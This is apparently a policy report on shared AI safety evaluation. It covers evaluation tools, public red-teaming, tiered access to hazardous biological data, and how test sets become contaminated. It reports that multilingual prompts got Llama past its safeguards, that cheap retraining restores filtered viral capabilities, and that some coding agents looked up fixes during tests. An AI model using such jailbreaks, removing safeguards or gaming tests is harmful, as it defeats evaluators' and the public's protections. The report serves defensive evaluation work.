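An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks, usually with target answers. The solver is the procedure for giving them to the model, which can be a single query or a long run in which an agent uses software tools. The scorer marks the result. If a test like OpenAI's included the faulty DNA recipe, the dataset would hold the recipe and the corrected temperature, the solver would send the recipe to the model, and the scorer might use a second model to check whether the reply matches the corrected temperature. To test a different model, the tester changes one setting and reruns the same code.

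Inspect can also run an agent's commands inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and it keeps a log of each run. If a British tester gets 60% and a Japanese tester gets 45% with the same code, they can compare logs and may find that one gave the model more attempts or a better instruction. Without common software, they would first have to rule out differences in their programs. This makes Inspect useful for the Network's joint tests as well as for testers working alone.

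AISI and two non-profit partners, Arcadia Impact in London and the Vector Institute in Toronto, also maintain Inspect Evals, a public collection of dozens of tests that outside programmers can add to. It includes LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse collection from which OpenAI took its 108 questions about laboratory procedures, and Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. A tester in Nairobi with enough computing power can download these and run them on an open-weight model the same day.

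Inspect does well on the points that the Commons leaves open. Its contents are public and named, and AISI has a strong reason to maintain it because AISI uses it in its own work on frontier models. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, switched from its own software to Inspect. When a competent tester with an alternative switches to a shared tool, that is better evidence of the tool's value than a ministry's endorsement.

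The collection's scores are limited as evidence because its questions are public, so a model could score high on LAB-Bench because its training data included them. A foreign institute that relies on Inspect gets AISI's software and many public questions, but not AISI's private questions, which would better show whether a new model is dangerous.

### Public red-teaming

Governments can also pool people and methods. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy et al., 2025) proposes cooperative public red-teaming, in which members of the public join specialists in attacking AI systems under common rules. It reviews three early exercises: a NIST pilot in the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme; one in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Virginia; and one in Singapore with the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

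The organisers of the Virginia exercise chose participants partly through an online qualifying round, and used NIST's list of generative AI risks to decide what counted as a failure. Will Knight reported in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (Wired, 2025) that a few dozen people attacked several systems over two days, including Meta's Llama model and a tool for making AI avatars. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. Some wrote to Llama in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu and got it to give information about joining terrorist groups. Participants also found that NIST had defined some of its risk categories too loosely to be useful.

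In Singapore, 54 participants from nine Asian countries attacked four language models in English and their own languages, mainly to find cultural stereotypes. Kennedy and colleagues conclude from the three exercises that public red-teaming gives meaningful results and that many countries could adopt it.

The finding about languages best supports that conclusion. A British institute that tests only in English could miss a weakness that any Telugu speaker might find by chance, and India is much better placed than Britain to recruit Telugu speakers. Frontier AI companies have some reason to welcome such help. According to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, companies at the New Delhi summit committed to strengthening evaluations across languages and cultures.

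The number 139 is much less informative. It depends on how many people took part, how hard they tried and how similar attacks were counted, so it cannot show whether one model is safer than another. A volunteer who speaks Marathi can also tell that a model has broken its rules about terrorism, but probably can't tell whether its advice on growing a virus would work. Public red-teaming is therefore good at finding holes in safeguards but poor at measuring dangerous capabilities.

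The exercise also shows how easily a pool can lose its participants' work. Ten months after the Virginia exercise, when Knight wrote about it, NIST had not published its report. A funder should settle in advance who will receive the successful attacks, how long developers will have to fix them, and when the organisers will publish the findings. Otherwise another country may spend money finding the same weaknesses.

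### How many data commons serve testing

Most data commons are unrelated to testing. The GovLab's *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025) analyses 60 that can support generative AI. About a third preserve culture, language or knowledge. The GovLab counts 13 that technical communities created specifically to advance AI, but their aims include better training data as well as benchmarking and model performance.

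The descriptions of the individual entries give a lower figure for testing. Only four of the 60 have testing or comparing models as a clearly stated function:

- MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation whose entry covers speech and driving data (it also runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark with hidden prompts).
- The UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository, which has collected datasets for training and testing since 1987.
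- OpenML, where researchers record their experiments in a standard form so that others can compare the results.
- Therapeutics Data Commons, which sets benchmark tasks in drug discovery.

A fifth, Harvard's collection of almost a million public-domain books, is meant for either training or evaluation. None of the five was set up to test for dangerous capabilities. The list has since grown to 85 entries, and none of the additions is mainly for testing.

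These counts probably understate what exists. The GovLab searched in English and warns that it likely missed projects in other languages. Its list also omits Inspect Evals, perhaps because programmers think of it as software rather than a data commons. Still, funders should know that very few of the dozens of existing data commons for AI help with testing.

The list is also a useful record of how pools survive or fail. The Lacuna Fund supported more than 75 datasets on subjects such as farming, health and under-represented languages. Its host organisation closed in July 2025 because of funding problems, and partners now help keep the datasets' website running. UK Biobank, which holds health data on more than 500,000 people, has a more stable arrangement. Researchers apply for access, pay a fee that depends on what they need, report every year and return their results for others to use. A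 test pool could copy this and require each user to return the score, the model's name and the settings, which would give the pool its own evidence that people use it.

### Why governments underfund shared tests

An invented example shows why governments may fail to build a pool that would benefit all of them. Suppose a good test set costs 20 units to make and is worth 4 to each government that uses it. A government that builds it alone loses 16, so it won't. If ten governments split the cost, each pays 2 and has a net gain of 2.

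If nine of the ten governments would build the test set anyway and share it freely, the tenth does better by staying out, because it gets the full 4 without paying. Any of them can reason this way, and if enough do, nobody builds the test set. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it also affects lighthouses and basic research.

Unlike lighthouses, test sets can also leak, which reduces their value. Assume that the original custodian never leaks, but that each additional government with a copy adds an independent 5% chance of a leak that destroys all the value. With ten holders there are nine additional copies, so the chance of no leak is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, and the expected value falls from 40 to about 25. This still exceeds the cost of 20, so the pool remains worth building, but the net gain falls from 20 to about 5.

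If each additional copy carries a 10% risk, a pool isn't worth the cost at any size. The expected total peaks at about 15.5 with nine or ten holders, then falls because each further holder adds more risk than benefit.

| Governments holding a copy | Expected value with no leaks | With a 5% leak risk per extra copy | With a 10% leak risk per extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 16.3 | 13.1 |
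| 7 | 28 | 20.6 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 40 | 25.2 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 30.2 | 10.8 |

With ten holders, a pool breaks even at a leak risk of about 7.4% per extra copy. Fairly ordinary security measures, such as whether staff may copy questions to their laptops, can therefore determine whether the pool is worth the money. Some of a pool's budget should go to the members with the weakest security, even if the other members would prefer to spend it on more questions.

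The example also suggests how to treat newcomers. At a 5% risk, each of the ten founding governments expects to gain about 0.52 after paying its share. If an eleventh government joins at the start and pays an equal share, the gain rises to about 0.58 each, because the saving on each share outweighs the added risk. If the eleventh pays nothing, the founders' gain drops to about 0.40 each. A rich country that wants a copy without contributing is asking the others to bear the risk it adds. The members may choose to accept that risk for a poor country, but they should do so openly.

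In a real pool, a leak may expose only some of the questions, and the members can replace those. But a leaked question about a pathogen could help an attacker, which is worse than losing the value of the test. The value of a test set also varies between governments. It is worth little to a government that has no experts to run it, and perhaps far more than 4 to one whose citizens use the model every day. The numbers in the example are useful mainly for showing that sharing a test with everyone and sharing it with no one can both be wrong.

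They also apply only to secrets. A leak can't hurt Inspect, because AISI has already published it, so the only obstacle to open software is the free-rider problem. AISI avoided this problem by building something it needed anyway and sharing it. This works when one government values a resource at more than its full cost. In the example, no government values the test set at more than 4, so the approach fails, and it may also fail for tests in languages that no rich government needs.

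Conditional pledges work better in those cases. Each of ten governments would promise 2 units, due only if the other nine promise the same. A government that refuses then risks having no test set at all, so it has less reason to wait for the others. If the test set is restricted, members can also exclude governments that do not contribute. If governments can all use a test without holding copies, most of the leak risk disappears and a larger membership makes sense again.

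Some countries will need help with their share. In New Delhi, the UN Secretary-General called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to finance skills, data capacity and affordable computing in developing countries. The South Centre wants closer links between summit projects like the Commons and the UN's work on AI. Paying for testers in the Commons' poorer member countries would be a sensible use of a small part of the fund, if governments provide the money.

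### Objections to the Trusted AI Commons

The most common complaint about the Trusted AI Commons is that it is voluntary. CPPR notes that the Commons requires no compliance and creates no liability, and warns that a repository with no binding agreement to audit AI systems in use may fail to produce AI that people trust. Basu (2026), in *What India’s Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, sees the Commons as part of a pattern in Indian diplomacy, since India has also promoted a global repository on digital public infrastructure and a UN portal on cybersecurity. Basu thinks such projects let India lead the Global South without taking positions that might upset a powerful partner, and that their results so far seem "relatively modest".

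Basu's criticism applies only partly to the Trusted AI Commons. It starts from an Indian official's plan for a repository of AI use cases, which sounds much more like the Global AI Impact Commons. Basu also grants that developing countries can benefit from repositories offered without conditions, and that seems right for a pool of test tools. A Tanzanian official benefits from a good fairness test whether or not a treaty requires anyone to run it, and a binding agreement would probably have attracted far fewer than 22 countries.

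But the secretariat could keep membership voluntary and still sign paid contracts with the people who maintain the most useful tests, with deadlines for fixing errors. An informal group that meets twice a year cannot repair broken software or correct a wrong answer key. Basu's suggestion that repositories publish criticism alongside "best practices" would also help. Each test could come with a list of its known faults, which would be more useful to a tester than the OECD's general statement that it has not vetted anything.

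A more serious objection is that the Commons offers little for testing severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment describes a shift in the summit series from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. When the OECD explained why the world needs open testing tools, its examples were biased medical advice, inappropriate content and invented legal precedents. These problems are real, and for many governments they are the most urgent, but a country could use every tool of this kind and still not know whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

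Supporters can reply that an open repository is the wrong place for the most dangerous tests, and that the Commons can still help indirectly. An institute that has learned to run a fairness test properly has learned much of what it needs for a biology test, including how to get a model's best performance and how to keep good logs. The Commons could also list restricted tests without holding them, with details of what each one measures, which institute has it and how to apply. The list would cost little, and without it a new institute may not know whom to ask.

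The reply is good but limited, and it includes the admission that the Commons alone will not let more countries test for dangerous capabilities. A funder concerned mainly with weapons or cyberattacks should probably put most of its money elsewhere and fund the Commons for the directory and the training.

Open sharing can also favour those who are already strong. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, criticise a trend of Global South countries offering their resources and access to their populations to help scale AI. Something similar could happen with tests. If Nigerian linguists publish a careful set of questions in Yoruba, American developers can train on it and sell a better product in Nigeria, while the linguists are left with a contaminated test. Nigerians might be glad of the better product, but the Commons' rules ought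 to let the linguists keep part of the set private.

The pool also depends on India, and a single host can lose interest, cut the budget or favour the tools that suit its own diplomacy. The federated design offers some protection, because the makers would keep their tools if the secretariat closed. But users would lose the directory they need to find those tools, and the Lacuna Fund's experience shows that a host can disappear for purely financial reasons. Inspect has the same weakness, since AISI does much of the work, but the code's licence would let another institute take it over.

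The Protein Data Bank has a more robust model. Five organisations in different parts of the world run it together, and each processes and distributes the data. The Commons could ask two or three of its endorsers, perhaps Brazil and Singapore, to keep working copies of its directory and the open tools. Copying public material would cost little, and the arrangement would give the steering group practical work between meetings.

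The United States has no veto over the Commons, which 22 countries endorsed without it, though CPPR also worries about what it calls "the US veto": Washington's rejection of global AI governance and promotion of its own technology abroad. American testers can use anything the Commons makes public, and American organisations such as Mozilla have helped to collect tools for it. The American absence matters more for things the Commons cannot supply, above all access to unreleased models, most of which belong to American companies.

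## Sorting data by hazard: publish, share with vetted testers, or hold

Any large programme, national or shared, will hold some data that anyone could safely read and some that could help an attacker. A single access rule will either restrict harmless data or expose dangerous data, so a custodian has to decide who may see each dataset. The most detailed scheme for doing this comes from biology and was designed for training data.

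### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4. A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn to do by training on it. The name resembles that of the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling live microbes, but the scales are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access rule |
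|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | No restriction; optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accredited users only, with hardware keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
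| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses that infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance, and the tightest monitoring inside such an environment |

The biggest step on this scale is from data that record a virus's genetic sequence to data that link a sequence to a trait. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the linked data to matter most, because cells and organisms are so complicated that a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genome alone. They admit that this is an assumption. Some models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and the levels will need revising if models learn to generalise far enough from sequences.

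The rules would apply only to new data. Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how changes in a human respiratory virus affect how well it evades antibodies. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would use a simple tool to classify it, probably as BDL-3. An institutional or regional committee would then review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body.

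Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to be independent because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has run much of America's research oversight, also pays for much of the research. They also want the rules to specify details such as virus families and quantities of data, because under earlier policies scientists were left to argue about what they could "reasonably" anticipate.

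*Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) discusses starting enforcement with either conditions on NIH grants or a mandatory federal regime. Grant conditions would be quicker to introduce but would not cover private laboratories that take no federal money.

The levels are based on hazard and do not depend on the user's nationality. But in practice an American board would have a great deal of power over foreigners, because most of the data in the upper levels come from the United States, as Rozenshtein and colleagues point out. A French virologist, for example, would need an American committee's approval to use these data. The scheme also depends on other countries, since restricting a dataset in Boston is ineffective if people can download it freely from another country. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long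 run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

### What withholding data does to a model

The case for the hazard levels depends on whether a model is worse at tasks related to data it has not seen. Two well-known biological models offer some evidence.

ESM3 is a model trained on proteins. Before training the version that anyone can download, its developers removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. This substantially reduced the model's ability to predict how mutations affect viral proteins but did little harm to its predictions for other proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

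In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training a model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. They found that the finished model, Evo 2, was poor at predicting the next letter in the genomes of such viruses. Its ratings of mutations in human viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements of their effects. When red-teamers gave it part of a viral protein to complete, its answers were effectively random.

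These results are hard to interpret without a second Evo 2 trained with the viruses left in, because models of this kind tend to do badly on viruses anyway. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* compares 41 viral datasets with 33 from cellular organisms and reports that the protein model ESM-2 did systematically worse on the viral ones, although its developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data.

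Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from AISI and Oxford, made the missing comparison for proteins. They trained ESM-2-type models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, and gave every model the same amount of training. They then checked how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

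At the largest model size, leaving out viruses lowered this correlation by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements but made almost no difference across 186 non-viral sets. The gap also grew with model size, since the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest with the full data, but by only 0.071 with the filtered data.

Filtering therefore works, but unevenly. Most of the drop in prediction scores was in one family, the retroviruses, and scores for some other families barely fell. The team trained each model only once and measured prediction, not anyone's ability to cause harm. Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate how much risk falls when these scores drop.

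The larger problem is that the lost ability can be restored. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might undo their precaution, and Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They further trained a 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses, and a control version on those of viruses that infect only bacteria. They measured each version's perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model treats as equally likely at each step. DNA has four letters, so a perplexity of 4 is equivalent to guessing.

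On 12 viral genomes that none of the models had seen, the original model had a median perplexity of 3.83, the control 3.73 and the retrained model 3.55. The retrained model's lead over the control was not statistically significant, and all three scores are close to what guessing would give. Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. The retrained model scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, and a specialist tool scored 0.8. This is a weak recovery, but the team had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have held it back.

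Maiwald and colleagues found a much stronger recovery. When they trained their filtered models further on the missing viral proteins, the models regained almost all of their lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing time. Further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of the original gap on one set of measurements and 33% on another.

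Filtering viruses out of ESM3's training data has also proved an imperfect safeguard. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* describes how researchers improved the open version by training it to imitate other protein models. Its predictions for viral proteins improved even though its original data contained no viruses, probably because the models it imitated had been trained on some.

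This evidence supports controlling access to data more than it supports developers' reliance on filtering. The $80 excludes the cost of finding the data, because most of the relevant viral sequences are already public. If the missing data were in a controlled repository, an attacker would have to get past the custodian or repeat the laboratory work, which would cost far more. There may still be time to restrict the most dangerous data in this way. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on biosecurity policy, notes that public databases hold millions of viral sequences but that few come with detailed measurements of infectivity or immune evasion.

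But data controls could make testing harder. To find out the worst that an open-weight biological model could do, a tester has to retrain it as an attacker would, which requires the restricted data. Without that data, a foreign institute could test only the weakened model that the developer released. *The time window before biological AI spreads* makes the related point that state-controlled datasets leave outsiders unsure what a model trained on them could do. A law based on the levels should therefore name safety testing as an approved use and allow foreign governments' testers to apply.

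### Applying the method to tests

The levels can't be applied unchanged to evaluation data. Three hundred questions are too few to teach a genome model much, but a person could read them in an afternoon. The custodian of a test should therefore ask what both a reader and a developer could do with it.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance for the Network, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, covers both. (ISED is Canada's innovation department.) It gives three reasons for withholding something:

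- The dataset contains dangerous information, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons or attacking networks.
- The results show how to defeat a model's safeguards, so a full report would give attackers instructions.
- Developers could train on the test items, deliberately or by accident, and so contaminate the test.

ISED also distinguishes three audiences. The public should learn enough to understand a result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and the Network's members, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need full details of the weaknesses in their own models to fix them.

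The order in which audiences should receive withheld data depends on the reason for withholding it, so ranking them by trust alone is not enough. A developer should be the first to receive a successful attack on its model, because nobody else can fix the model. It should be among the last to receive a held-out test set, because it could train its models on the questions. A foreign testing institute needs those questions but can often wait for the attack. If a custodian labels a package "restricted" without giving the reason, some of it will probably go to the wrong people.

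The reasons for withholding data also differ in how long they last. An attack on a safeguard loses most of its danger once the developer has fixed the weakness and checked that the fix works on related models. The risk of contamination stops mattering when the custodian retires the test. But instructions for growing a pathogen may remain dangerous for decades. Custodians should therefore record why they are withholding each item and set a date for reviewing the decision, so that they don't keep withholding material after it has become harmless.

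The answer key often needs tighter control than the questions. A question about why a laboratory procedure failed may reveal little, but a reader can learn from its answer how to make the procedure work. A custodian could let a visiting expert read the questions to judge their relevance, but show the key only to the people who mark the replies.

When a dataset has to stay private, ISED recommends publishing the methods used to build and check it, descriptive information, and perhaps some invented examples. For a virology test, this could mean the number of questions, the skills they cover, the authors' qualifications, the experts' scores and three sample questions about a harmless virus.

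### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is an example of this. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied OpenAI's 350 held-out virology questions, developed the test with outside virologists and other partners. Götting and colleagues published the results in 2025. The test's 322 questions, many of them with images, are about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. They concentrate on knowledge that people usually learn by working in a laboratory and that is harder to find in a textbook.

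Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, even though they could use the internet. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original study, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. With 322 questions, chance could move o3's score by about five points either way, so its lead over the average expert is too large to be explained by chance. AISI's results on its own private biology questions indicate that models have improved a great deal since then, so o3's score is now useful mainly as a baseline.

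SecureBio and its partners published the method and the scores but share the questions only with vetted users. Both the hazard and the risk of contamination justify restricting the questions.

The arrangement puts everyone else at a disadvantage. Outsiders cannot see the questions, so they have no direct way to find out whether an expert average of 22% means that the questions are very hard or that some answers in the key are debatable. The custodians also decide, in effect, which governments can use one of the best-known tests in the field, and private custodians need not treat a Kenyan institute's application the same way as a British one. A government that helps to pay for such a test should ask for published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, much the same protections that Bloomfield and colleagues want for scientists.

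### Four invented datasets

The table applies this method to four hypothetical datasets a government might own. "Trusted testers" means vetted staff at public institutes and independent laboratories, whatever their country.

| Dataset | Public | Trusted testers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 harmful prompts in 12 languages | Most of the prompts, and the method | All the prompts | The public prompts, and any attacks that worked on their own models |
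| Cyber range: a simulated company network | A description and a small practice network | The full network and its solution | Scores and a summary of how their own model behaved |
| 300 virology questions with answers | Method, expert scores and harmless samples | Questions and key, under an agreement | Half the questions, for their own testing |
| Questions based on classified weapons knowledge | A statement that testing took place | Only people with clearance from the owning state | A general finding |

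Most harmful prompts are requests that any malicious user could think of, such as a demand for a racist joke in Swahili or a fake bank message in Polish. They come without answers, so publishing them gives attackers very little, and it helps testers in smaller countries a good deal because they can correct bad translations and add their own prompts. The owner should still keep perhaps a fifth private to check whether developers have trained on the rest. If a prompt reliably defeats a model's safeguards, the owner should take it out of the public set until the developer has had time to respond. The owner should also remove prompts that themselves contain dangerous technical details.

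A **cyber range** is a set of simulated computers with weaknesses for an agent to find. If all the weaknesses are old and well known, publishing the range would do little direct harm, but it would contaminate the test, so trusted testers should get the full range and the public a smaller one for practice. Developers can learn where their model succeeded without receiving the complete route through the network. If the range contains an unfixed flaw in real software, the range's owner should tell the software's maker at once and remove the flaw from every shared copy until a fix is available.

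**Virology questions.** The hazard and the risk of contamination are both reasons to share these only with vetted testers. Developers are harder to decide on, because they need good biology tests during training, long before any government sees the model. Refusing them everything would make the models less safe, but a developer that holds the whole set can't use it to give the public an independent result. A reasonable compromise is to give developers 150 questions and reserve the other 150 for outside testers. This makes the results less precise, since a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points on 150 questions, compared with under six on all 300. Paying virologists to write more questions would solve this.

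**Classified weapons knowledge.** Secrecy law will usually forbid the owner from sharing this dataset with anyone who lacks clearance. Even the marks are sensitive. If a model describes three ways to build a component and the tester marks only one as correct, the developer has learned a state secret. The developer should therefore get a general finding, for example that the model gives serious help and needs stronger safeguards, and the owner's experts can advise on a remedy without revealing anything secret. Close allies might share more under existing intelligence agreements. Everyone else will have to take the finding on trust or test the model with public information, which is a good reason to reserve this category for knowledge that really is secret.

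A government will be tempted to move datasets down this table, because officials are blamed for leaks but rarely for tests that foreign institutes could not run. Anyone who wants to restrict a dataset should have to write down which of the Canadian reasons applies, not just that the data concerns biology, and what a less restrictive option would expose.

### The case for leaving data open

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, are sceptical of broad limits on biological data. Their report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance which data points give a model a dangerous ability. Data that could teach a model to make a virus more virulent may also teach it to recognise a virus harmless enough to carry a vaccine. Limits would therefore force developers to exclude "large swaths of data", which would hinder research, and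 the best models depend on having as much data as possible.

The Academies want federal agencies to fund high-quality biological datasets, carefully record their origins, and make them public. They call such data a strategic national asset, a term others also use to justify keeping data within the country. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* describes the overall approach as investment combined with monitoring. Officials could watch for a large new dataset linking viral sequences to transmissibility, which would be an early sign that models may soon gain a worrying capability.

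Supporters of data levels reply that they do not want broad limits either. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should be posting such data "anonymously on the internet". She and her co-authors would keep most data open and have governments regularly reassess the restrictions. She also argues that experts have been bad at predicting AI's future abilities, so it is worth preparing for the worst cases even without knowing when they might arrive.

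The newer evidence helps her side on one point, since it seems that excluding data need not mean excluding much of it. Maiwald and colleagues compared a narrow filter, which removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, with a broad one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. In their 650-million-parameter model, the narrow filter removed 0.11% of the data and the broad one 4.8%. The narrow filter still had more than 60% of the broad filter's effect on viral proteins, and neither did much harm elsewhere.

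But the experiment does not address the Academies' point about benefits. A model that predicts mutations in human viruses poorly is also less useful to vaccine designers, and no filter in the study separated good uses from bad ones. Vetted access works better than filtering because vaccine designers can apply for the data and train a model to which access stays controlled.

One weakness of monitoring is that nobody can recall a dataset after thousands of people have downloaded it. Monitoring makes most sense for BDL-1 and BDL-2, where much similar material is already public and mistakes do less harm. For the small amount of new data at the top of the scale, it is safer to restrict access first and relax it later, because only that order allows mistakes to be corrected.

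### Outbreaks

Scientists need to share data quickly when a new disease appears, and access rules could slow them down. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post favourable to the proposal, tests this exception against the events of early 2020.

Researchers published the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, which might well fall under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the proposed rules, a panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone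 knew how serious the outbreak was, and that decision might have been needed before the panel had met.

An exception that starts automatically would be better. For example, data on any newly detected human pathogen could stay open for 90 days unless the board voted to restrict a particular dataset. This is risky because measurements of how a new virus might become worse are most dangerous when nobody is immune to it. The board could reduce the risk by leaving data from deliberate enhancement experiments out of the exception, since a vaccine team can usually start work without it.

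The outbreak problem hardly affects evaluation data. Nobody needs the Virology Capabilities Test to design a vaccine, so its custodian can keep it closed throughout an epidemic. Custodians should check their questions afterwards, though, because researchers may have published many of the answers during the epidemic.

### Who can afford to qualify

Restrictions also favour rich institutions. A large American university has lawyers to negotiate a data agreement and security staff to meet its terms, while a small laboratory in Nairobi may have neither. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that secure environments with enough computing power for AI are expensive. They want Congress to fund a shared platform, with user fees to help run it. That would help small American laboratories, but foreign ones would benefit only if the platform admitted them and they could afford the fees.

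A slow process can also exclude people. NIH committees have sometimes taken months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and each new project needs a new request. The National Academies describe a faster system at the NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health data on American volunteers. An institution signs one agreement, and its researchers then take training, pass an exam and accept a code of conduct. After that they can start new projects without a separate review. By December 2024 more than 1,000 institutions had signed. The programme is a less useful example for AI research, because researchers cannot take models they train on the data out of the system.

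Judd (2026) proposes something similar for biological data in general, with a single data-use agreement to replace the current incompatible ones and a federated system for managed access. Such an agreement would suit the NSCEB's Web of Biological Data, and safety tests even better. The Network's ten members could agree on one form of vetting, so a tester approved by Japan could apply for a Canadian test without being vetted again. Each dataset's owner could still refuse access, but would have to give a reason based on the hazard.

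Scientists also need a reason to take part. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic who serves on promotion committees, notes that universities reward researchers for publishing data and code openly. Most committees would give little credit for a carefully restricted release, and the researcher would have to maintain the access system for years. A funder can change this by paying for a custodian from the start and counting each approved user's work as a result of the original grant. Otherwise many researchers will publish everything or share nothing, because both take less work than managing access.

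## Keeping a test set valid when others use it

A custodian may have good reason to hide questions that nobody would call dangerous, because contamination can spoil a test on any subject.

The resulting error can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. If a model has memorised the answers to a virology test, it will look too dangerous, and its developer may face an unnecessary delay. A developer that holds the questions could also train its model to fail them. Learning to refuse one particular list of harmful prompts makes a model look safer than it is, which puts the public at risk. Secrecy therefore matters a great deal for tests of refusals, even though most of their prompts would do little harm if published.

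### How a test gets into training data

The simplest way for a published test to end up in training data is for people to repost its questions and answers on pages that a developer later collects with the rest of the web. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real open-source projects, was the usual test of coding agents until OpenAI gave it up in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for some tasks, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, names GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview among them. Many developers train on the same open-source projects, so a model could have learned the fixes even if nobody had copied the test.

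Paraphrases are harder to catch. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained one that does this with different variable names. The team found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from programming contests.

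Developers' usual filters look for shared strings of text, so they miss nearly all of this overlap. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates from the contest problems, and all the filters together removed less than 11%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed less than 1%. Much of the overlap is nobody's fault, because tasks such as flattening a list are standard exercises.

Synthetic data, which developers produce with other models, makes the problem worse. A developer may have a model rewrite existing examples many times, and if a test question is among them, the rewrites will include near-copies of it that no filter recognises. Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of such copies by generating four variants of each of 125 reasoning puzzles and mixing the 500 variants into a training set of 10,000 examples. Three small models trained on this mixture scored 13 to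 17 points higher on the 125 puzzles than versions trained on clean data. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 puzzles from the same test that had no copies in the mixture.

A test can also leak through ordinary use. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that every query to a closed model sends the full question to the developer's servers, where the developer could store it. An agent with internet access may not even need to be trained on the answers, because it may be able to find them during the test, which NIST calls "solution contamination". Some agents working on SWE-bench Verified looked in a project's version history and found information about how its programmers had later fixed the fault.

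### Markers, fresh questions and rotation

The simplest defence is a marker string, a long random sequence that the custodian puts in every copy of the test. Honest developers can search their training data for it and drop any file that contains it. If a model can later complete the string, it was almost certainly trained on such a file. If it can't, that is very weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the test questions, because a forum post discussing a question won't contain the marker and a dishonest developer can delete it.

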